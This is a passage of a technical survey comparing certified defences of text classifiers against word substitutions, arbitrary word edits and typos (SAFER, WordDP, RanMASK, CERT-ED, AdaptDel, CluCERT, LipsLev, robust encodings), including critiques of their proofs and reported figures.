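Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with the two interval methods of 2019, which they retrained for their own synonym sets. On IMDB with a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method and 78.74% for Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' method. SAFER led the better of the two by about 18 reviews in a sample of 1,250. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

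SAFER's lead was larger on Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels. On 6,500 reviews, its certified accuracy was 24.92%, against 14.00% and 12.36% for the interval methods. All three figures are low. A classifier that gave every review the same label would be perfectly robust, and its certified accuracy would be 20% if the five labels were equally common. That is about five points below SAFER's result but above those of both interval methods.

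The main gain came from stronger networks. SAFER certified 82.03% of the IMDB reviews with a character-level network and 87.35% with BERT. An ordinary BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under a known word-replacement attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that their BERT must score at least 87.35% under the same attack, but this holds only if all the attack's replacements come from the certified synonym sets.

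### One method, several lists

The method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own experiments and 79.74% in the SAFER experiments. An easier synonym list may explain part of the 5.5-point difference, but several other things also changed between the experiments.

Ye and colleagues retrained the network, and in later reruns by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the choice of network and its tuning shifted this method's result by about nine points. The test reviews also differed, although the 5.5-point gap is about three times the standard error for samples of this size. Ye and colleagues do not mention using the language-model filter of Jia and colleagues. Leaving it out would give the attacker more options and should lower the figure, so it cannot explain the increase, but it could hide part of the effect of an easier list.

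The thresholds alone do not show which list is stricter. In the same vector space, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 would admit more words than the usual distance limit of 0.5. SAFER also does not limit each word to eight synonyms. However, removing the common component of the vectors tends to lower the similarity between words, so fewer pairs may reach 0.8.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing the list itself in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the paper that introduced CISS. They ran the interval method and SAFER on the substitution table of Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter or any limit on the number of changes. They call this table "more complicated" than SAFER's. The figures are certified accuracies on IMDB in per cent.

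| Synonym list | Interval training | SAFER with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: eight neighbours, filtered | 74.2 | – |
| Ye and colleagues: cosine of at least 0.8 | 79.74 | 87.35 |
| Zhao and colleagues: eight neighbours, unfiltered | 68.60 | 69.20 |

Between the last two rows, the interval method loses 11 points and SAFER loses 18, which cuts SAFER's lead from 7.6 points to 0.6. SAFER's larger drop is expected from the overlap theorem, because more distant synonyms lower the overlap of many words at once and the losses multiply. On Yelp reviews, the interval method is ahead, 83.81% to 80.63%. CISS itself certified 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp with the same table, about seven points more than the better of the other two.

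The two evaluations also differed in ways other than the list. Zhao and colleagues required 99.9% confidence where Ye and colleagues had required 99%, and they trained the networks themselves. The best noise set for one list also may not be the best for another. Oddly, the accuracy Zhao and colleagues report for SAFER under an actual attack equals its certified accuracy to two decimal places on both datasets. This could be a real measurement only if the attack succeeded on every review that SAFER classified correctly but could not certify.

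A cleaner experiment would keep the noise sets fixed and vary only the attacker's list. SAFER's votes would then not depend on the list, so one could collect them once and recompute q_X for each list without retraining or rerunning the network. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report such a comparison.

### WordDP and a shared synonym set

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, take their proof from a standard for protecting databases. A random procedure is differentially private if changing one record alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Their method, WordDP, treats the text as a database and its words as records, and averages the network's scores over random versions of the text with at most L replaced words. Versions on which the scores barely change get more weight.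 If the guarantee holds for up to L changed words, the certificate requires

(score of the top label) > e^(2ε) × (score of the runner-up).

At ε = 0.5, the top score has to be at least 2.7 times the other score, and at ε = 1.5, at least 20 times. Hardly any IMDB reviews met the condition at ε = 1.5.

WordDP builds its list from GloVe vectors and assumes that all synonyms of a word have the same synonym set, which isn't true of lists of near neighbours. Making it true would mean merging whole chains of synonyms, which would put "good" and "bad" in the same set in Jia and colleagues' list.

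Even with shared sets, the proof has a gap when L is smaller than the number of replaceable words. Differential privacy requires the original and altered texts to have the same possible random versions, but they don't when the number of changes is limited. Suppose "nice" is the only substitute for "good", "movie" is the only substitute for "film", L = 1, and the network answers "positive" whenever the text contains "good". The versions of "good film" are "good film", "nice film" and "good movie", two of which are positive. This satisfies the certificate's condition for any ε below about 0.34. The attacker submits "nice film", whose versions are "nice film", "good film" and "nice movie". Only one of these is positive, so the label changes despite the certificate.

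The experiments cannot show whether the gap matters in practice. Wang and colleagues measured how often certified texts were still classified correctly after an attack within the L-word limit. In the best setting this was 97.2% on IMDB but only 71.9% on AG News, although accuracy on the unaltered texts was close to 100%. The attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary database, while the certificates covered a list based on GloVe, so some of the failures may come from substitutions outside the certified set. Bouri and colleagues object more generally that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which is often unrealistic.

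WordDP needed 6.25 seconds to certify an IMDB review, while SAFER needed 230.35. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to computing overlaps. But a word's overlap depends only on the synonym lists, so one could compute it once for the whole vocabulary. Much of the difference may therefore come from the implementation.

### Later methods and their lists

Text-RS, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, adds random noise to the word vectors, as UniT does. Its synonyms are the five nearest words within a set distance in counter-fitted GloVe space. The proof asks for more noise on words whose farthest synonym is far away. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of the noise on word i, d_i the distance to its farthest synonym, and m the number of replaced words. A certificate then requires, for each word,

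σ_i ≥ 2 √m × d_i / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are a lower limit on the top label's vote share and an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Defending against 25 replacements thus takes five times as much noise as defending against one. Zhang and colleagues define m as the share of replaced words, but their proof works only if it is the number.

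Their results tables report accuracy under attack on 500 texts per dataset, not certified accuracy. For example, a convolutional network on IMDB has 82.3% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 77.5% for interval training. Several of the attacks use other sources of synonyms, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness on the five-neighbour set that the theorem covers.

*CluCERT* uses a much broader set of substitutes, drawn from WordNet synonyms, neighbours in a vector space and specialised word lists for each subject. It discards random versions whose overall meaning, as measured by BERT, differs too much from the original's, and tunes the threshold for each task. The classifier is GPT-3.5. The certificate covers an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, and it applies to a shortened text from which a language model has removed the less important words.

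*CluCERT* hides random positions in a text and fills them with similar words. Its proof assumes that the original and attacked texts become identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. This would be true if the positions stayed blank, but each replacement depends on the word it replaces, so the texts become identical only if the original word and the attacker's word receive the same replacement. SAFER's q_x measures this difference in replacements, and *CluCERT* has no corresponding term computed from its synonym lists. Its bound includes a factor between 0 and 1 for the stability of the replacements, but a factor below 1 makes certificates easier to obtain, so it cannot compensate for different replacements.

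## Certificates for a limited number of arbitrary word edits

A certificate built on a synonym list does not hold if the attacker uses a word outside the list. RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) present in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, does not need a list. The attacker may replace only a limited number of words, but each replacement can be any word, including a misspelling or a meaningless string.

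Zeng and colleagues object that earlier certificates require the defender to know how the attacker will choose synonyms. Published attacks vary too much for the defender to know this. TextFooler chooses from up to 50 neighbours of each word, BERT-Attack uses a language model to propose substitutes based on the sentence, and DeepWordBug scrambles, replaces or erases characters.

These certificates allow any replacement word but limit how many positions can change. With a limit of five, they don't cover replacing ten words with listed synonyms, which a synonym certificate would cover. They do cover a single change from "good" to "g00d", which a synonym certificate would not, so neither certificate implies the other.

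### Masking most of the words

RanMASK makes thousands of copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each copy behind a blank symbol, classifies the copies and takes the majority label. A changed word that happens to be hidden cannot affect the label of that copy. If the text has h words, each copy shows k of them and the attacker has changed d, then the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

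Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a 40-word news item with four visible words and five changed ones, Δ is 0.43. The other 57% of the copies are identical to copies of the unaltered text, so they get the same labels.

Let p be the correct label's share of the vote on the unaltered text, and let β be its share among only those copies that show an attacked position. By the theorem, the attack can lower the correct label's vote by at most βΔ. Only copies that show a changed word can switch, and only those that were correct before have a vote to lose. A certificate therefore requires

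p − βΔ > 0.5.

β depends on which positions the attacker picks, which the defender cannot know. Setting β to 1 is always safe. Zeng and colleagues instead set it equal to p after finding the two nearly equal at randomly chosen positions, but an attacker would choose the positions that matter most.

A ten-word review with three visible words has 120 possible copies. If the classifier is right on all 36 copies that show the word "love" and on 54 of the other 84, then p is 0.75, and Δ for one changed word is 0.3. With β set to p, the test gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, so the review gets a certificate. But if the attacker replaces "love", all 36 copies may switch, and the correct label then loses with 54 of 120 votes. With β = 1 the test gives 0.45, and the review correctly gets no certificate. The two values of β are equal when the vote is unanimous, so the shortcut of setting β to p does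 most harm when the vote is divided.

In the main reported result, more than half of the AG News texts keep their label under any change of five words, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences keep theirs under any change of two. Both word counts appear to be one too high. The classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The table gives the AG News results, along with the largest number of changes that a unanimous vote could certify in a 40-word text and the medians from a rerun that Huang and colleagues made for comparison with CERT-ED.

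| Words masked | Accuracy (%) | Published median | Limit for 40 words | Median in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

When 40% of the words are masked, a changed word stays visible in 60% of the copies. The 40% of copies that hide it are too few to guarantee a majority, yet the published median is one. The same impossible value appears for SST-2 at masking rates from 20% to 40%.

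The likely cause is the stopping rule. As the article describes it, the procedure raises the number of changed words until the condition fails and then returns that number, which is one more than the proof covers. The rerun's result was exactly one word lower at all three masking rates it shares with the original study. If this reading is right, RanMASK certifies four changed words on AG News and one on SST-2.

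### One inserted word

RanMASK measures change by the Hamming distance, which is undefined when two texts differ in length. Adding "honestly" to the front of "the film was good" therefore takes the text outside the perturbation set, no matter how large the certified radius is. Deleting the last word as well restores the length, but these two edits produce "honestly the film was", which differs from the original in all four positions.

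The gap matters in practice because published attacks such as BAE-I and CLARE insert words. The proof fails for insertions because it relies on masked copies that keep every word in its original position. Inserting a word at the front shifts every later word by one position, so the masked copies of the original and edited texts no longer match.

### Deleting words at random

Randomized deletion avoids this by removing words and closing the gaps. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *RS-Del* to detect malicious program files, and CERT-ED extends it to text and to more than two labels. The classifier makes many copies of the text, deletes each word in each copy independently with probability ρ, the deletion rate, and takes a vote over the copies.

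CERT-ED computes its certificate from the received text, which is the one the classifier votes on. A certificate of radius r guarantees that every original the attacker could have turned into the received text with at most r edits has the same label as the received text.

Suppose the attacker substituted r words. A random copy of the received text has lost all r substitutes with probability ρ^r. Such a copy contains only words that the original also has, in the same order, so the original produces it with the same probability. The votes on the two texts can differ only on the remaining copies, a share of 1 − ρ^r. At worst, the top label loses that whole share and the runner-up gains it. If a is a lower limit on the top label's share of the vote and b an upper limit on the runner-up's, the label cannot change as long as

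a − b > 2(1 − ρ^r).

This is SAFER's condition with the product of overlaps replaced by ρ^r, which is the same whichever words the attacker changes.

Insertions and deletions need a more general comparison because the two texts differ in length. The proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, possibly with other words in between. It compares only the copies made up entirely of those words. Random deletion alone can reduce both texts to the same words, so the classifier doesn't need random insertions or substitutions.

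### Three radii from one vote

Take a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote on the received text of 0.9 for the top label and 0.1 for the runner-up.

If the attacker may substitute words, four substitutions leave 0.9^4 = 65.6% of the copies unaffected. The top label can fall by 34.4 points to 55.6%, and the runner-up can rise to 44.4%. A fifth substitution could put the runner-up ahead, so the radius is 4.

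If the attacker could only delete words, the original would contain words that the received text lacks. After five deletions, a copy of the original loses all five of those words with probability 0.9^5 = 59.0%, and then behaves exactly like a copy of the received text. These copies contribute 53.1 points to the top label and 5.9 to the runner-up. Even if the other 41 points all went to the runner-up, it would reach only 46.9. Six deletions could change the label, so the radius is 5.

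If the attacker can only insert words, the received text contains every word of the original plus some extra ones. With 15 insertions, 0.9^15 = 20.6% of the received text's copies have lost all the extra words. The runner-up label has 10 percentage points of the whole vote. Even if all 10 come from these copies, the top label still has 10.6 points among them, so the original would get the same label by a narrow margin. With 16 insertions it might not, so the radius is 15.

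| What the attacker may do | Certified radius, rounded down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute, with or without other edits | log_ρ((2 + b − a) / 2) | 4 |
| Delete, or delete and insert | log_ρ(1 / (1 + a − b)) | 5 |
| Insert only | log_ρ(1 + b − a) | 15 |

The last two rows swap if edits are counted from the original text to the attacked text, which gives a radius of 5 for insertions and 15 for deletions. AdaptDel defines its set this way, so its insertion-only and deletion-only figures can be compared with those of CERT-ED only after swapping the labels. When all three kinds of edit are allowed, the distance is the same in both directions and the radius stays at 4.

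A substitution is the most damaging edit because it counts as one edit but leaves the original and edited texts each with a word that the other lacks. The worst attack therefore consists entirely of substitutions, so a certificate that covers them also covers insertions and deletions with the same radius.

Text-CRS also certifies robustness to inserted and deleted words. Huang and colleagues calculate that these certificates amount to a certified edit distance of zero for any text longer than two words, because each covers only some of the texts within a given distance.

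### What the deletion rate allows

At a deletion rate of ρ, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than log_ρ 0.5 edits. This limit is 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. A higher rate allows a larger certified radius but leaves less text for the classifier to use.

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words deleted at random and tested it on five datasets. LUN contains unreliable and reliable news, and SatNews contains satirical and genuine news. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered texts in per cent, followed by the median certified radius in words.

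| Dataset (average length) | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38 words) | 94.8 | 93.3 / 2 | 91.7 / 3 | 87.8 / 3 | 25.1 / 0 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5 | 89.6 / 1 | 88.3 / 2 | 85.6 / 3 | 68.0 / 6 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0 | 97.8 / 3 | 97.8 / 6 | 97.8 / 10 | 84.2 / 25 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2 | 98.9 / 3 | 98.3 / 6 | 96.1 / 10 | 86.9 / 19 |
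| SatNews (385) | 94.2 | 95.6 / 2 | 93.2 / 5 | 92.1 / 8 | 85.8 / 16 |
| *Ceiling* | | *3* | *6* | *13* | *68* |

On the spam and LUN data, the median radius reaches the ceiling at deletion rates of 80% and 90%. The deletion rate limits the radius there, and raising it further increases the radius with little or no loss of accuracy up to 95%. On IMDB, the median stays well below the ceiling throughout. The median radius of two words at 90% is less than half the average number of changes in the attacks of Yang and colleagues.

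At a rate of 50%, the median radius is zero on all five datasets. The upper limit on the radius is then one, and reaching it would require certainty that the vote is unanimous, which no finite sample of copies can provide.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, using the same base model for both. At a deletion or masking rate of 90%, CERT-ED was slightly more accurate on the four datasets with longer texts, and its median radius was at least as large, even though it also covers insertions and deletions. RanMASK did better on AG News, with 92.4% accuracy and a radius of 4. Its blanks preserve the positions of the visible words and the length of the text, which helps when only four words remain, but in long texts they can reduce the model's accuracy. At a rate of 95%, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50.0%, no better than guessing, while CERT-ED's was 85.6%. CERT-ED also took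 about a third as long to run because its copies of the text are shorter.

### Why sentiment allows smaller radii

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have almost the same average length, so length cannot explain why the radius is 2 for IMDB and 6 for SpamAssassin. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is often local and may depend on a single adjective, whereas signs of fake news are spread across the whole text.

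In a simple model, a text has s telling words, any one of which is enough for the classifier to give the right answer, and the classifier guesses between two labels when it sees none of them. At a deletion rate of 90%, a copy contains no telling word with probability 0.9^s, so the margin of the vote is 1 − 0.9^s. The formula for all edits then gives a radius of 0 for one telling word, 2 for five, 3 for ten and 6 for forty. The median radius of 2 on IMDB would fit a typical review having about five telling words.

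Zeng and colleagues describe the same effect for masking. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, a masking rate above 50% hides it in most copies. On SST-2, RanMASK's accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked. At 90%, which leaves only two words visible in a sentence of about 20, the model could not learn the task.

For some texts, a small radius is also the right result. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one word apart, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be certified at radius 1 for either. A synonym list would avoid this conflict by excluding "hates", but a set of arbitrary edits includes it. On sentiment data, part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy therefore reflects real changes of meaning, and a better proof could not close that part.

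### Longer texts

For high deletion rates, the largest radius that can be certified is roughly 0.7 × n/m, where n is the length of the text and m is the average number of words left in a copy. The limit is therefore proportional to the length of the text divided by the number of words the classifier needs for the task.

The results within each dataset follow this pattern only in part, because the deletion rate was the same for all lengths. Huang and colleagues divide the test texts into four groups by length and report the number of texts that each certificate covers, from which the radius can be calculated. On AG News at 90%, the median radius rises from 2 words in the shortest group, which averages 27 words, to 4 in the longest, which averages 51. On IMDB it is 2 in the first three groups and 3 in the longest, which averages 461 words. On the LUN data it is 5 in the shortest group and reaches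 the maximum of 6 in the other three.

Very long inputs, such as program files, can still be classified accurately at very high deletion rates. In Huang and colleagues' malware experiments, a deletion rate of 99.5% gave a median radius of 137 bytes, with accuracy of 96.5% compared with 98.9% for the unsmoothed detector. The files were roughly a quarter of a megabyte, so a copy still contained more than a thousand bytes after deletion. However, 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of such a file, while two words are almost 1% of an average film review.

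### AdaptDel: a rate that follows the length

A single deletion rate is a compromise between short texts, which become unreadable, and long ones, which could bear more. With AdaptDel (November 2025), Huang and colleagues let the rate depend on the length |x| of the text:

deletion rate = max(ρ₀, 1 − k/|x|).

Here ρ₀ is the minimum rate, and k is the number of words that an average-length text keeps at that rate. If ρ₀ is 90% and the average length is 230 words, k is 23. A 460-word review also keeps 23 words on average, so its rate is 95%. For substitutions, which leave the length unchanged, the higher rate raises the ceiling from 6 to 13. Short texts stay at 90%, because a lower rate would leave many of them with a radius of zero.

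The earlier proof no longer applies, because an inserted word now changes the rate at which the classifier deletes all the others. Each possible copy becomes more or less likely by a factor that depends on how many words it keeps. The new proof assumes the worst-case classifier, whose correct votes all fall on the copies that lose the most probability. The procedure finds this classifier by sorting copies by the number of words kept and adding them greedily until they reach the known vote share, as in a knapsack problem. It then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals r edits, and increases r until one could change the label. The bound is valid but not always the tightest possible.

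Like CERT-ED, AdaptDel certifies all texts within r insertions, deletions and substitutions of the input. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best k in each group. Huang and colleagues tested both on IMDB, SpamAssassin, LUN and five-way ratings of Yelp reviews. The mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points. The gains were largest for the longest texts and small for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

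The median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about four more edits. In CERT-ED's results for texts of a few hundred words, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts covered by about ten million.

### Large language models

*CluCERT* (December 2025) applies RanMASK's Δ to GPT-3.5, using only the model's interface and no retraining. Its average radii for word substitutions are 1.58 on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News. On the same shortened inputs, RanMASK reaches 1.24 and 2.78, and SelfDenoise, which has a language model fill in the blanks, reaches 1.38 and 3.08. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average radii are 1.16 for *CluCERT*, 0.80 for RanMASK and 0.92 for SelfDenoise.

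The guarantee has other weaknesses besides the problem with different replacements for the original and the altered word. The method sets the stability factor in the bound equal to the vote share. This is RanMASK's shortcut for β, and it fails in the same way when the attacker picks the decisive word. The theorem limits how far the vote over all versions can move, but the method counts only the versions in the largest group of similar meaning. An altered text has its own versions and its own largest group, so the limit does not apply to this vote.

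In the third step, a language model shortens the text by choosing which words to keep. Changing one word of the full text can alter that choice and so change several words of the shortened text. A radius of three on the shortened text therefore does not guarantee robustness to even one word change in the full text, which is what the attacker edits.

The mathematics results also show that arbitrary substitution can fit a task poorly. In a word problem, replacing "three" with "five" usually changes the correct answer. A sound certificate of radius 1 would mean that the model gives the same answer whichever number replaces "three". The method is intended for substitutions of similar words, but its formal perturbation set allows any word.

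### Work from 2026

Restricting where edits may occur also makes it more practical to certify against arbitrary words. The certificate in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (May 2026) covers only an appended suffix, and the advantage of this restriction grows with the share of corrupted words. When random replacement corrupts half of the words, accuracy before certification is 88.8% if only the suffix is affected and 3.8% if the whole prompt is. The certificate assumes the rest of the prompt is intact, so it does not cover an attacker who can edit the request itself.

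The average-case guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues (November 2026), which takes less compute, works with any smoothing method that has bounds of the kind derived above, including random deletion. A fast test uses one random copy of the input and approves the input if, for example, the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled, unaltered examples so that the share of wrongly approved inputs stays below a chosen level.

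In their ImageNet experiment, which used images rather than text, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the inputs, with 1,950 classifications per certificate. The quicker test needed only one classification, and 56.1% of the inputs passed it. Running the full procedure only on the inputs that failed the test raised the certified share to 72.4%, with an average of 779 classifications. The 2.3-point gain over ordinary smoothing came from inputs that passed the quicker test but that the full procedure did not certify.

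## Certificates against typos and other character changes

A certificate for one arbitrary word edit covers misspelling "film" as "flim", but it also covers replacing "film" with "disaster", which is much harder for a classifier to withstand than a typo. A perturbation set built from character changes excludes "disaster", which makes it feasible to allow misspellings in several words or even all of them.

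### Specifying a typo set

A typo set depends on which characters may replace which others, whether the attacker may also insert, delete or swap characters, how many changes the attacker may make, and whether the first and last letters of a word must stay unchanged.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allow only substitutions, and their reported set sizes imply that each letter has a single substitute, a neighbour on an American keyboard. With one substitute per letter, a sentence of n letters has n variants with one typo and n(n − 1)/2 with two. The largest sets they report for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contain 206 texts for up to one typo, 21,116 for up to two and 1,436,026 for up to three. These are exactly the counts for n = 205 when the original sentence is included. Any letter may change, including the first, so "your" can become "tour".

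*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker make one edit in every word. The attacker may insert any lowercase letter, delete a letter, substitute any letter or swap two adjacent letters, but may not change the first or last letter. This restriction comes from psycholinguistic studies of how people read scrambled words.

For the word "film", the two rules give these numbers of misspellings:

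| Edit | One keyboard typo | One edit, outer letters fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 4 | 50 |
| Insertion | 0 | 76 |
| Deletion | 0 | 2 |
| Swap | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **129** |

There are 76 insertions, not 3 × 26 = 78, because "fiilm" and "fillm" can each arise in two ways. For a word of n letters with no doubled letters, the second rule gives 26(2n − 3) spellings, counting the original. Multiplying the counts for the four words in "the movie was miserable" gives 431,842,320, the figure that Jones and colleagues report. With up to three keyboard typos, the same sentence has 1,351 versions.

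The second set is much larger, but it doesn't contain the first. The first set includes keyboard typos that change an outer letter, such as "tour" for "your", and it allows three typos in the same word.

### Keyboard typos inside a simplex

The box used for synonyms suits an attacker who can change every position. It is too large for an attacker limited to three typos, because it also covers texts in which every letter has changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead use a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to higher dimensions.

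Let x be the text written as one long list of character vectors, and let p₁, …, p_M be its versions with exactly one typo. For a budget of δ typos, the method moves each version δ times as far from x:

z_m = x + δ(p_m − x).

The simplex contains every weighted average of x and the points z_m, including every text with up to δ typos. With δ = 2, for example, the text with typos 3 and 8 lies halfway between z₃ and z₈. If the attacker makes fewer than δ typos, the remaining weight goes to x.

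The first layer of the network computes weighted sums, which reach their extremes at the corners of the simplex. Evaluating that layer at the M + 1 corners is therefore enough to find the smallest and largest value of each output. The usual interval rules then give bounds for the remaining layers.

Suppose a first-layer output depends on ten letters. A typo in one of them lowers it by 0.3, and a typo in any of the other nine lowers it by 0.1. Two typos can therefore lower the output by at most 0.4. The simplex bound is 0.6, because it counts the worst typo twice, and the bound from a box covering changes to all ten letters is 1.2. The bounds loosen further in later layers, because each layer receives a separate range for each of its inputs. The proof therefore allows one input to take its worst value for a typo in the first word while another takes its worst value for a typo in the last.

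The network was a shallow character-level convolutional network trained with a budget of three typos. The table shows the percentage of test texts that it classifies correctly under every permitted combination of typos. Huang and colleagues established the entries with a single figure by exhaustive search. The entries with a range follow because robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

| Typos allowed | SST | AG News |
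|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.2 | 87.6 |
| 1 | 73.1–74.2 | 87.1–87.6 |
| 2 | 73.1–74.2 | 87.1 |
| 3 | 73.1 | – |

These are exact robust accuracies, so certified accuracy can't exceed them. Huang and colleagues give certified accuracy only in charts, for up to six typos. They describe it as comparable to the exhaustive search results where exhaustive search was feasible. On AG News, exhaustive search required too much computation beyond two typos.

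Certifiable training reduced accuracy on unaltered text less on AG News than on SST. On AG News, its accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 89.5% for normal training. The normally trained network's accuracy fell to 65.1% with two typos. Adversarial training did much better on AG News than on SST, with an exact robust accuracy of 81.6%.

### Limiting the effect of each edit

The simplex cannot handle insertions and deletions, because x and its altered versions must have the same length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) handles them with a limit on how much one edit can change the classifier's scores. The method is called LipsLev, after the Lipschitz constant, the mathematical name for such a limit. Levenshtein distance is edit distance, here counted in characters.

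Let g be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival. If one character edit can change g by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG, so the certified radius is

g / G, rounded down,

taking the rival that gives the smallest value. With a margin of 1.3 and G = 0.5, the radius is 2.

For a network with one convolutional layer, G is a product of three numbers:

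- the largest change that one edit can make to the sequence of character vectors, which is either the length of the longest vector (for an insertion or deletion) or the greatest distance between two vectors (for a substitution)
- the combined strength of the convolution's weights over all the positions in its window
- the size of the difference between the final weights of the two labels.

Inserting a character shifts every later character by one position. The shift alone does not change the result, because the network sums the convolution's outputs over all positions. To compare sequences of different lengths inside the network, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a version of edit distance for vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

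Ordinary training makes G far too large for certification. In one comparison on SST-2, an ordinary network reached 87.2% accuracy on unaltered text, but G was 129 and no text was certified. LipsLev divides each layer by its own limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1. In the same comparison, this lowered accuracy to 66.6% and raised certified accuracy to 7.2%. Penalizing large values of G instead did not work, because the network either stayed uncertifiable or gave nearly every text the same label.

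The main results are for the first 1,000 test texts of AG News. The LipsLev network correctly classified 74.80% of these texts when they were unedited.

| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, a character-level attack | 62.20 | 46.47 | 7.32 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.07 | – | 29.12 |
| LipsLev certificate | 38.80 | 13.93 | 0.0097 |
| Interval bounds | 29.10 | – | 31.54 |
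| Random deletion | 4.60 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

At distance 1, the exact robust accuracy is 62.07%, which is 23 percentage points higher than the accuracy LipsLev certifies, because LipsLev's bound is loose. At distance 2, robust accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%, so it is unclear whether the certified 13.93% is low mainly because the network isn't robust or because the bound is loose.

Two of the baselines are weaker than they could be. One is the interval method, which adapts Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' method and applies it to networks trained for LipsLev. Interval training was impractical because an AG News text can have 85,686 versions at distance 1, compared with 722 under the keyboard rule. Even so, the interval method beat LipsLev on SST-2, by 33.94% to 14.68% at the widest gap, but it took slightly longer than exhaustive search, which gives the exact answer.

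The random deletion baseline is RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues developed for malware. Its bound works equally well for characters and words. But at the 90% deletion rate used here, a news item of 240 characters keeps only about 24 scattered letters, and the network had never trained on text like this. The network's accuracy fell to 48.20% before any attack. On SST-2, RS-Del still certified more texts than LipsLev at distance 1 on the same networks (22.40% against 14.57%).

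LipsLev works best on long texts. On a dataset of fake and genuine news articles, one network had 95.9% accuracy on unaltered text, and its certified accuracy was 88.9% at distance 1, 76.0% at distance 2 and 4.3% at distance 10. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design may also help, because summing scores over more positions can produce larger margins without changing G.

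On AG News, the result falls from 87.1% for two keyboard typos to 13.93% for two arbitrary edits because arbitrary edits give the attacker a far larger set of possible changes, the network used for them is less accurate even without an attack, and the proof is looser.

### One code for many spellings

Jones and colleagues replace each word with a code before classification, which avoids the need for bounds on the network. They choose the codes so that a word and its typos usually share one. The classifier receives only the codes, so it can be any network, including BERT.

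The codes start from the 100,000 most frequent English words. Two words are linked if typos can turn both into the same string, as "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". If all linked words share a code, no permitted typo can change the code of a word in the vocabulary. But links form chains, as they do with synonyms, so "at" ends up with the same code as "about" although the two have no typo in common.

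A second version therefore splits the groups where doing so separates frequent words with little loss of stability. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent one, so some rare words can receive more than one code. One example is "abet", whose typo "aet" could also come from "at".

Each word still has few possible codes, so one can compute the exact robust accuracy by running the classifier on every combination. For 66% of the SST-2 test sentences, all the typos led to the same sequence of codes. Jones and colleagues counted a text as a failure if it had more than 10,000 combinations, as 0.009% of the test examples did.

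The table gives average percentages over six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, with one edit allowed in every word.

| System | Unaltered text | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | – |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
| Codes for whole groups and BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
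| Codes for split groups and BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The codes lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary text by ten points, but BERT keeps almost all of the remaining accuracy under attack. Limiting the number of misspelt words would make little difference to the worst case, since on every task some attack that misspelt only four words was as damaging as an unlimited one.

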